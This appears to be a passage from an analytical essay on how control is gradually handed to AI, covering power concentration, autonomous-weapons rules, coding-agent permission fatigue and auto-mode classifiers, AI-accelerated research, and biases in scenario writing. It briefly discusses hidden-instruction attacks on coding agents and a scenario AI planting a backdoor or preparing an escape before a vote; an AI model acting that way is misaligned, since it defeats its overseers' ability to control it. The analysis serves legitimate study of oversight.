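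They measured competition by how evenly states shared the world's power. A state's share is its average share of six things: total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If state i has share pᵢ and there are n states, then

concentration = √[(Σpᵢ² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)].

The result is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if a single state has everything. Milner and Solstad treat low concentration as strong competition, because more states can then challenge each other. They found that years with low concentration had more wars and military disputes.

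When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in the use of a technology rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. In a system of 100 states where a few equal powers hold everything, concentration would fall by about that much if the number of powers rose from 11 or 12 to 15. At the faster growth rate, countries would use about 14% more of each technology after ten years than at the slower rate, and almost twice as much after 50 years.

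The timing partly supports a causal reading. Past changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but past adoption didn't help predict concentration. The link also became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

The study's historical example is Sweden, where parliament had rejected state funding for railways for over 25 years and private attempts had failed. Parliament agreed to pay after the Crimean War broke out in 1853. People already knew that railways could move troops, but the war made defence more urgent. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on railways. However, concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. By the study's estimate, that would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point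 a year, so the nearby war probably mattered more than the slow change in the balance of power.

The study has other limits. It contains tens of thousands of observations, but every country shares the same concentration figure in a given year, so the main measure has only 188 yearly values. Adding the world's average level of democracy reduces the estimated effect in the yearly data by about a third. Power is also hard to separate from technology, because building factories raises a country's steel production and energy use, though Milner and Solstad got similar results without those two measures. Their data cover physical equipment, and software may spread differently because a company can copy it in seconds.

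Milner and Solstad's theory suggests caution in calling every rivalry an arms race. They expect less competitive pressure when two states hold much of the world's power, partly because those states can cooperate to keep a technology from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. AI 2040's deal between the United States and China relies on a similar concentration of power. In Milner and Solstad's study, competition also works through governments' choices to fund a technology or stop protecting its opponents. Competitive pressure makes these choices more likely, but Sweden took a generation to make one.

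### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The review can therefore be waived when delay would do the most military harm. The directive still makes officials answer for what they approve, and it may discourage developers from proposing weapons they couldn't test properly.

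Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks operate by consensus, so any participating state can block a binding agreement. In 2023 the member states asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but none is in force.

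The General Assembly can't bind states either, but its votes show their positions. In November 2024 its disarmament committee backed further talks by 161 votes to 3. Russia voted against, and Ukraine and Poland were among the 13 that abstained. A year later 156 states supported a similar resolution, but the United States, which had voted in favour in 2024, joined Russia in opposing it. A new president changed America's vote, although the previous administration hadn't wanted a binding treaty either.

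Earlier weapons treaties suggest how such a ban might fare. In 1995 the Geneva forum banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had come to depend on them, and the ban has largely held. Landmines were more useful to armies. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had accepted the ban on anti-personnel mines, and for more than ten years it influenced what they bought and trained with. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they came to see the ban as a danger to their own defence and decided they needed mines again. All five have left the treaty.

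A rule that people must choose the targets would restrict armies less today than a ban on guidance software. Soldiers also have a reason to want people to keep that decision, since a drone that confuses two similar vehicles may kill their comrades. The rule would be difficult to verify, because an inspector can count mines but can't tell from the outside whether a drone waits for permission before it attacks. A software update could also remove that step overnight. An army that kept the rule would have to trust its enemy to do the same, while jamming gave both sides a reason to break it.

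## Coding agents: control handed over one task at a time

Armies let software control the last seconds of a drone attack because the enemy jams their signals. Programmers have handed over far more of their work under no such pressure. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands by itself. Its developer can record when people approve, refuse or interrupt its actions, so programming is the best-measured case of delegation. According to Anthropic, people who use its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

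### How a programmer stops checking

Suppose a programmer at the freight company wants to delete a few hundred test accounts from the customer database, and the AI makes a mistake that would also delete real customers' accounts.

At first the programmer uses AI only for suggestions. The AI proposes a line of code, and the programmer reads it and presses a key to accept it. The programmer can spot any mistake before it gets into the file, and the code does nothing until the programmer runs it.

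A few months later, the programmer gives such jobs to an agent that asks for permission before each command. The programmer can still refuse the deletion, but if it is the fortieth request of the afternoon, they might approve it without reading it carefully.

The programmer gets tired of the requests and clicks "don't ask again" for a whole class of commands. The programmer can still watch the agent and interrupt it, but the deletion takes about a second.

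Eventually the programmer describes a task in the evening and looks at the result the next morning. That is early enough to catch a bug in new code that customers aren't using yet, but if the agent deleted customer records overnight, they can't be recovered unless someone kept a backup.

The request for permission was therefore the last chance to stop the deletion. People are bad at reviewing every command, even though cases like this seem like a good reason to keep doing it.

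### What approval catches

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

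Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands and let the other 110 through.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent run longer. But real users also approve 97% of permission requests. A careful user might approve nearly as many, since most requests are harmless, but the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to reconcile with careful reading.

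Programmers pay more attention when the agent shows them a plan before it starts. They reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They seem to have kept much of their control over what the agent sets out to do, but given up most of it over how the agent does it.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

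Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between human inputs. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action beforehand.

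This is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect of experience. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. A user also has to be watching to interrupt. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January, up from less than 25 in the autumn.

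Those long turns grew steadily, without jumps when Anthropic released better models. According to the study, this suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The study also found that people were giving the agent less freedom than it could have handled. If so, delegation can keep growing for some time even without better models.

Most of the agents' actions were low-risk. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't always see whether a customer reviewed the work later.

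### Delegating personal decisions

People who ask an AI what to say to a partner can't test its advice the way programmers can test whether a program works. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of this kind of dependence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. It counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values.

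The most common type of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, not technical work. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

By this definition, losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. A programmer who forgets how to write a database query is in the same position, as long as they can tell whether the agent's query did what they wanted.

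The study's most important finding for a selection account is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore make them more disempowering without anyone intending it, and a competitor that refused to do this might have less satisfied customers. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the people giving feedback had changed.

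### Default settings and orders from above

Some of this delegation results from decisions by people whose names are public. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Until then, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps.

By then many users had made the choice themselves. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that control the computer directly. A quarter of sessions started with the checks switched off. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already had a similar automatic reviewer. A different head of product at Anthropic would probably have made the same change within a year. If Anthropic had insisted on manual approval, impatient customers could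 have turned it off or moved to Codex.

Anthropic had more freedom over what replaced the approvals. It could have removed them without a replacement, which would also have pleased impatient users. Instead it built a classifier that ignores a user's broadest permissions while auto mode is on, so some programmers now have more protection than before. Competition may even favour better checks. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could trick coding agents into harmful actions, and advertised the results. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

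Managers have also ordered their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more people. Later that month the head of the language-learning company Duolingo sent staff a similar memo. In August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had not started using AI coding tools within days and had no good reason. The healthcare company Garner Health has made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

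These orders mattered a great deal to the people who received them. But executives in different industries issued much the same order within months of each other, so the identity of any one executive explains little about the trend. We can't tell from the timing whether they had seen evidence that AI helped or were copying a fashionable policy.

### Do teams that delegate more do better?

The strongest form of the selection claim is that teams that delegate grow faster than the rest. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Those customers may already have been faster, and a pull request can range from a new product to a corrected spelling mistake.

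Even if auto mode caused the whole increase and every extra change earned money, the gain would be one-off. A company with 1% of its market might grow to about 1.25% and then stay there. To take over an industry, the company would need delegation to keep producing new advantages, or it would need to reinvest its gains better than its rivals do.

Experiments on whether AI speeds up programmers have given mixed results. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced developers to complete tasks with and without AI. They took 19% longer with it, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now than in 2025,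 but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much.

Developers who refuse to work without AI, even for pay, will keep using it whether or not it helps their employers grow. They may prefer it because it makes them faster, but they were just as enthusiastic in 2025, when it was slowing them down. A survey by METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

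Company profits show even less evidence of a large advantage from delegation. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. If delegation were already giving its users such an advantage, that share should have risen as the agents improved.

But profit is an imperfect test of selection. If every software company halves its costs by delegating and then cuts its prices, no company earns more, yet one that refused to delegate would still lose its customers. A better test would be to compare the growth of similar companies that delegate different amounts over several years, but coding agents are too new for that. For now, outside the AI industry, copying and expectations explain the spread of delegation better than faster growth does.

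### When the software is AI

AI companies are a special case because they use agents to build the next agents. Faster work this year can therefore produce better tools next year, and selection depends on this kind of repeated advantage.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to argue that coding agents had at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

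People may also review much of the new code less carefully. If someone merges eight times as much code but spends the same number of hours reading it, they spend an eighth as much time on each line, on average.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured progress in the models themselves. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

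METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. If the 80% figure is right and Anthropic now moves a times as fast as before, its pace without AI's help would be 1 + 0.2(a − 1) times its old pace. Dividing that by a gives the fraction of its current speed it would keep.

| Estimated acceleration | Pace without AI, compared with the old pace | Time Anthropic now needs for a year of progress without AI |
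|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 9.3 months |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 7.5 months |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 5.8 months |

On the middle estimate, a company that gave up AI assistance would fall four and a half months further behind each year if its rivals progressed at Anthropic's current rate. In a race where leads last a few months, companies have a strong reason to keep using it. Anthropic's 14-day wait limits this kind of use only for the newest model.

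These figures depend on a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain, and readers can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers. The test scores cover well-defined tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the results may not apply to messier work. Lorica also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

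Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, according to the news site Decrypt, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which implies that about one in eight did not. AI can write most of the code even when people are involved in most changes, because an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it.

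If both assessments are right, two companies that rely heavily on AI for coding have gained very different amounts of speed from it. One reason may be that writing code isn't what limits AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. The two companies also measured progress differently, which could explain part of the difference between their gains.

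Google's position may be changing. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent progress. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and choose which experiments to run with it. The lab hasn't disclosed how large that part is, and Kavukcuoglu says full self-improvement is still far away. Choosing experiments is a bigger handover than writing code, because it gives agents the kind of decision a programmer makes when rejecting an agent's plan.

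### Completing tasks and governing

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how far such handovers should go. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

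Newsweek reported that Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, while Axios stood by its story.

The distinction is clear for a single car. The passenger chooses the destination, legislators set the speed limit, and anyone can compare the car's accident record with those of human drivers.

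It applies less easily to a town's housing office. An AI system begins by summarising applications for public housing. Later it ranks them and decides the simple cases, and an overworked manager asks it to define which cases count as simple. When the councillors want to change the rules, the AI drafts three options and forecasts how many families each would house. The AI has only done the tasks people gave it, and the councillors still vote. Yet it influences who gets a home, what the rules are and which alternatives the councillors hear about.

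Human officials already do all this, and few people would say that housing clerks govern the town. Councillors can question an official, ask a colleague for a second opinion or hire someone else. They could keep the same powers when AI does the work, if they can still find competent people and independent advice. But if the office has no experienced staff left and every available AI system is built on the same two or three models, any replacement for their adviser will be similar to the one they dismissed.

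By completing many tasks, AI can therefore come close to governing, even if nobody proposes that it should. Gradual disempowerment would look like this within a single office. Whether it happens depends less on the number of tasks than on whether people still set the aims, can recognise a bad result and can take the work back without serious loss. Programmers who reject 39% of an agent's plans still set many of the aims. But if most of them approve a dangerous command when shown one, they are less able to recognise a bad result.

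The housing office could measure its dependence by having staff decide 50 randomly chosen applications a month without AI, then comparing their decisions with the system's. It would have to start while staff still knew how to do the work and were willing to. When METR tried a similar comparison with programmers, many of them already no longer wanted to work without AI.

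## Why scenario writers favour decisions

Scenario writers favour decisions partly because they make better drama. AI 2027's endings depend on a committee's 6–4 vote over a dangerous AI, which makes a better climax than a programmer who stops reading permission requests. People also tend to look for someone behind an outcome when a process would explain it better, and scenario writers use methods that make decisions easier to record than gradual change.

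### Looking for the person in charge

In 1985 the management researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich used the term "romance of leadership" for the habit of explaining an organisation's results by its leaders. They studied how much attention newspapers, academic journals and students paid to leadership, and ran three experiments in which people judged what had caused an organisation's results. Bligh and Schyns report in *The Romance Lives On* that participants who read about extremely good or bad results were more likely to credit or blame the leader than subordinates or outside events, even when those were equally likely causes. Collinson, Jones and Grint (2018) argue in *'No More Heroes'* that such accounts appeal to people because it is reassuring to have a simple cause for events that have many causes. Human extinction is about as extreme as a result can be, so readers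 of AI scenarios should be even more inclined to credit or blame a leader than readers of company reports.

A related finding has failed to replicate. In 1987 Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 MBA students a fact sheet about a company. Every version had the same figures, but one paragraph varied, attributing the company's success to its leaders, its employees, the market or government regulation. Students who read about leadership rated the company as more profitable and less risky. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, in *The Romance of Leadership*, repeated the experiment with 292 MBA students and then 448 working adults, and found no reliable difference in either rating. When they pooled the two groups, the only difference was in how favourably people saw the company overall. On an 11-point scale, this averaged 7.38 for leadership, 7.31 for employees and 6.88 for regulation. If this small difference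 is real, readers preferred success that came from people, whether leaders or employees.

Bligh and Schyns also describe a 2003 experiment in which observers gave individuals more credit and blame than groups, although the researchers had changed only the label. Readers of a scenario may likewise give "the President" more credit and blame than "logistics companies". Still, a popular belief in the importance of leaders can be partly right. Quigley and Hambrick assumed that Americans had come to see chief executives as more important, and found that the executives' measured effect on company performance had also grown.

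People may also assume at first that a single action is deliberate, then correct themselves if they have time. Rosset (2008) drew this conclusion in *It's no accident* after showing participants sentences such as "She broke the vase" and asking whether the action was on purpose or an accident. Participants who had 2.4 seconds to answer called 22% of the typically accidental actions intentional, compared with 15% for those who had five seconds.

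Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found no such effect of time pressure. Eisenkoeck (2019) repeated the experiment online with 294 people and got 32% and 27%. The hurried participants also made more mistakes on sentences with an obvious answer, such as "He sneezed from allergies", but the gap was still five points after Eisenkoeck excluded everyone who had made more than one such mistake.

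The bias is therefore small, and even hurried people recognised most accidents. A broken vase is also a poor model of how an industry changes, because thousands of people act on purpose when companies adopt AI, and perhaps none of them intends the overall result.

Studies of how people learn about such patterns are more relevant. In the early 1990s Mitchel Resnick of MIT taught school students to program simulated traffic. Two of them programmed each car to slow down if another was close ahead and otherwise to speed up to the limit. They added a police radar trap, which they thought caused the traffic jams. When they removed it, jams still formed and drifted backwards, even though every car drove forwards. Resnick called the students' expectation the centralised mindset, the assumption that a pattern needs a leader or some outside cause. He worked with only a few students, so his examples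 illustrate the mistake but don't establish how common it is.

Michelene Chi, who studies how people learn science, found that students make similar mistakes about diffusion. Ink spreads through water because its molecules move at random. More of them leave a crowded area than enter it because more of them are there. Students often explain the spread as if the molecules were trying to reach empty space. In a 2012 paper, Chi and colleagues suggested that students apply the pattern of an ordinary story, in which a character with a goal causes the result step by step. This pattern works for the circulation of the blood but fails for diffusion and natural selection. Students learned more about diffusion when the researchers explicitly taught them how patterns can emerge without a controller.

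### Changing the last step

Writers of scenarios with two endings have to decide where the endings separate. In a study published in 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a man who dies in a car crash on his way home from work. In one version he takes an unusual route, and in the other he leaves at an unusual time. When asked to complete "if only...", about half of those who read about the unusual route changed the route. Hardly anyone changed it in the other version, where he drove his usual way. When people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they tend to replace something unusual with what normally happens.

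They also undo what someone could have controlled. In a 1991 experiment by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues, a man gets home too late to save his wife from a heart attack after several delays, including an obstacle on the road and his own decision to stop at a bar. Participants mostly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the story. Ruth Byrne, a psychologist who studies how people imagine alternatives, argues that people thinking about a choice already have two possibilities in mind, doing it and not doing it, whereas for a blocked road they usually think only of what happened.

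When events are otherwise alike, their order also affects which one people imagine going differently. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram described two players who each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. The first gets heads and the second gets tails. Nearly nine in ten people found it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently, though changing either would have won the prize.

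Readers can therefore easily imagine a late committee vote going differently. AI 2027's disaster also depends on OpenBrain's decision to let Agent-4 run its cybersecurity, but that decision came earlier and looked normal at the time. Similarly, readers who want to save the cement company may imagine the board refusing the fifth handover, although the first was far easier to reverse.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

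Adding an event to a prediction can never make it more probable, because the first event happens in every future where both do. People often make the mistake of judging otherwise, which is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman tested it in 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the typical estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow, and the typical estimate was 0.47%.

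The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have objected that some experiments of this kind use the word "probable" ambiguously, and that people make fewer mistakes when asked how many cases out of 100 fit a description. The objection is weaker here because professional forecasters were estimating the chance of an event, and each saw only one version of the question.

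Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones do. The chance that the whole scenario happens is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose people could lose control of an industry in any of 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will. A scenario with named actors and dates can therefore convince readers more than a selection account that is more likely to be true. But a selection account can also be more probable simply because it is vague enough to allow almost any outcome.

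Readers can also mistake the dates in a single detailed scenario for a forecast. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader complained that one of the creators of AI 2027 had told everyone there were one or maybe two years left. The creator answered that the team had published a spread of possible dates, and that their own median had been 2028. The reader replied that many people had taken 2027 as the forecast anyway.

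### What a tabletop exercise records

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing AI 2027. In these exercises, players take roles such as the American president, the head of the leading AI company, the Chinese leadership or the AI systems. In each round, they announce what they will do over the next few months, and a facilitator then decides what happens and how far AI has advanced.

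Intelligence Rising, a game by Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, covers a longer period. Teams play governments and technology companies, choosing policies and deciding which research to fund. Each turn represents about two years, and new capabilities become available as research advances. In 2024 the organisers reported lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between teams often made the situation unstable, and good outcomes usually required cooperation. Teams reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

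Both games therefore include competition. A team that slows down can watch another overtake it, which gives players a feel for the substitution question that they might not get from an essay. But only a few players compete, and each controls a whole company or country. If eight players each make one move in each of eight rounds, the record contains 64 decisions, each attributed to a named player. The games leave out the depot manager who lets AI answer complaints and the pricing team that stops checking quotes.

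Treating a company as one player also hides the main change that a selection account describes. In gradual disempowerment, chief executives keep their title but lose the ability to understand their company's choices and carry them out. The player who acts as chief executive always has that ability. A facilitator can announce that AI now does half of all office work, but players will experience this as news rather than as something they did.

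Exercises are also limited by what players think of. When a reader asked why Agent-4 hadn't planted a backdoor before the committee's vote, Kokotajlo said that nothing like that had happened in the group's exercises, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Its absence from the exercises is weak evidence that a capable AI wouldn't do it.

### Games whose result nobody chooses

Role-play doesn't have to favour decisions. In the beer game, which MIT developed to teach management, four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Every week, each orders beer from the next in the chain, and deliveries arrive after a delay. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

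The players' orders nevertheless swing up and down. They order too much while waiting for deliveries, then stop ordering when the beer arrives all at once. In 1989 John Sterman of MIT reported that teams' costs were on average ten times the lowest possible. Afterwards players often blame the customers, whose orders they imagine fluctuated wildly. New players produce much the same swings. The game has roles and turns like any tabletop exercise, but players repeat one small decision for dozens of weeks, and fixed rules determine the consequences.

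Economists have even tested markets without people. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared human traders in an experimental market with computer programs that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The programs achieved nearly 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did, so who was trading made almost no difference to that measure. Later work showed that prices don't always settle with such simple traders, so the result doesn't mean that a market's rules determine everything.

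Some simulations now include AI traders. In Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft researchers released in 2025, AI agents search for products on behalf of customers and negotiate with agents that represent businesses. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast answer 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A business that waited for a person to approve its quotes would do badly in this market. But the simulation starts after AI has taken over the negotiations, so it can't show how companies came to hand them over.

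An exercise about delegation could borrow from all three. Twelve players would each run a freight company for 40 quarterly rounds, deciding in each round which tasks to give to AI. Customers would move towards faster and cheaper companies, and taking a task back would become more expensive the longer AI had done it. The organisers could run the game 20 times with different players, then 20 more with a law that makes directors liable for decisions they can't explain. If changing the players had little effect on the results and adding the law had a large one, selection would explain most of what happened in the game. The organisers would still have to choose how much delegation helps a company, so they could learn what follows from an assumed advantage but not whether real companies have it.

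### How writers choose what to vary

Scenario writers who don't use games can build the same preference into their method. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, developed scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team began with 25 factors chosen for "decision relevance", meaning that a change in the factor would alter important choices about policy, investment or research. The team then narrowed these to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They included whether AI can speed up its own development at least threefold, whether one developer leads by at least a year, and whether at least 20 countries have agreed to restrict advanced AI.

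The team treated each of the nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations. It discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

Job losses and rapid AI adoption were among the original 25 factors, but the team left them out of the nine because it considered them effects of other factors, such as how capable AI agents are. In a selection account they are also causes, because job losses weaken people's influence over governments and adoption by some companies puts pressure on the rest. A yes-or-no question also suits a treaty better than a slow loss of influence does, because a slow loss has no obvious date when the answer changes.

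The team sometimes put usefulness ahead of likelihood when choosing scenarios. It said it left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. This is a sensible way to prepare a government for trouble, but it means that the number of remaining scenarios involving misuse is not evidence that misuse is probable.

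### When a focus on decisions is justified

People can believe something for bad reasons and still be right. Someone who thinks Kennedy's choices mattered in October 1962 might be romanticising leadership, but the generals did recommend an air strike and Kennedy did refuse. The experiments are a reason to check decision-centred accounts carefully, but they aren't evidence against any particular one.

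Another practical advantage of such accounts is that writers can use them to advise people who are able to act on the advice. This reason fits AI 2040 better than AI 2027. When a reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked whom the group was trying to reach, the reply was that its first priority was being correct, its second was explaining its ideas to a wide audience, and reaching powerful people was "maybe third". If being correct comes first, the fact that committees need advice doesn't justify AI 2027's focus on one.

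Concrete scenarios are also easier to criticise. AI 2027 specifies which AI runs OpenBrain's security and when the committee votes, so a reader could point out that the AI might have prepared an escape. Nobody could have found that flaw in a general warning about misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project asks people with policy proposals to write out what would happen and check whether the plan works only if a major actor behaves against its own incentives. One reader objected that President Trump often acts on impulse, so incentives are a poor guide to what he will do. The reply was that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its supporters can explain why they expect it.

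Another reader pointed out that every scenario makes assumptions about authority, such as who may decide and who can overrule them. If nobody has the authority to order a pause and enforce it, a scenario about a pause tests very little. Legal authority may not be enough either. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Writers of a useful scenario therefore have to explain why people obey the decision, especially when a rival offers them jobs.

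The best argument for concentrating on decisions is that a rare choice may account for most of the avoidable risk. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

| | Futures without a deciding crisis | Futures with one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all futures | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster if nobody prepares | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of disaster with the best preparation | 28% | 20% |
| Contribution to total risk if nobody prepares | 27 points | 8 points |
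| Risk that preparation removes | 1.8 points | 6 points |

The total risk is 35%, and less than a quarter of it comes from crises. Yet crises account for about three quarters of the 7.8 points that preparation could remove. Given these figures, someone could reasonably predict that the outcome will come from competition and still spend most of their time on the crisis. They would do so because they expect effort to help there, so we couldn't infer their prediction from their focus.

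The conclusion holds only if preparation helps little in the other 90% of futures. If taxes, liability laws or better oversight could reduce the chance of disaster there from 30% to 20%, they would cut the overall risk by 9 percentage points, more than the crisis plans would. Writers who study only decisions are unlikely to learn which figure is closer to the truth. They may then conclude that no slower remedies exist because they haven't looked for any.

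### Why outcomes look inevitable afterwards

Selection accounts also benefit from a bias, in their case hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely four outcomes had been. Participants who weren't told the result gave a British victory an average chance of 34%, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Being told an outcome also changed which facts participants considered relevant, so that the evidence seemed to point to that outcome. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates. Gilad Feldman and colleagues replicated the effect in 2021.

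Anyone who knows that farming spread almost everywhere is like Fischhoff's informed participants. They can easily see the advantages of farming, and the centuries when people in Britain largely gave up cereals look like a delay before a known result. Knowing the outcome would shape histories of AI in the same way. If people lose control of their institutions by 2050, historians will find plenty of competitive pressure in the 2020s to explain it, but if people keep control, historians could point to the same decade's pauses, lawsuits and public anger.

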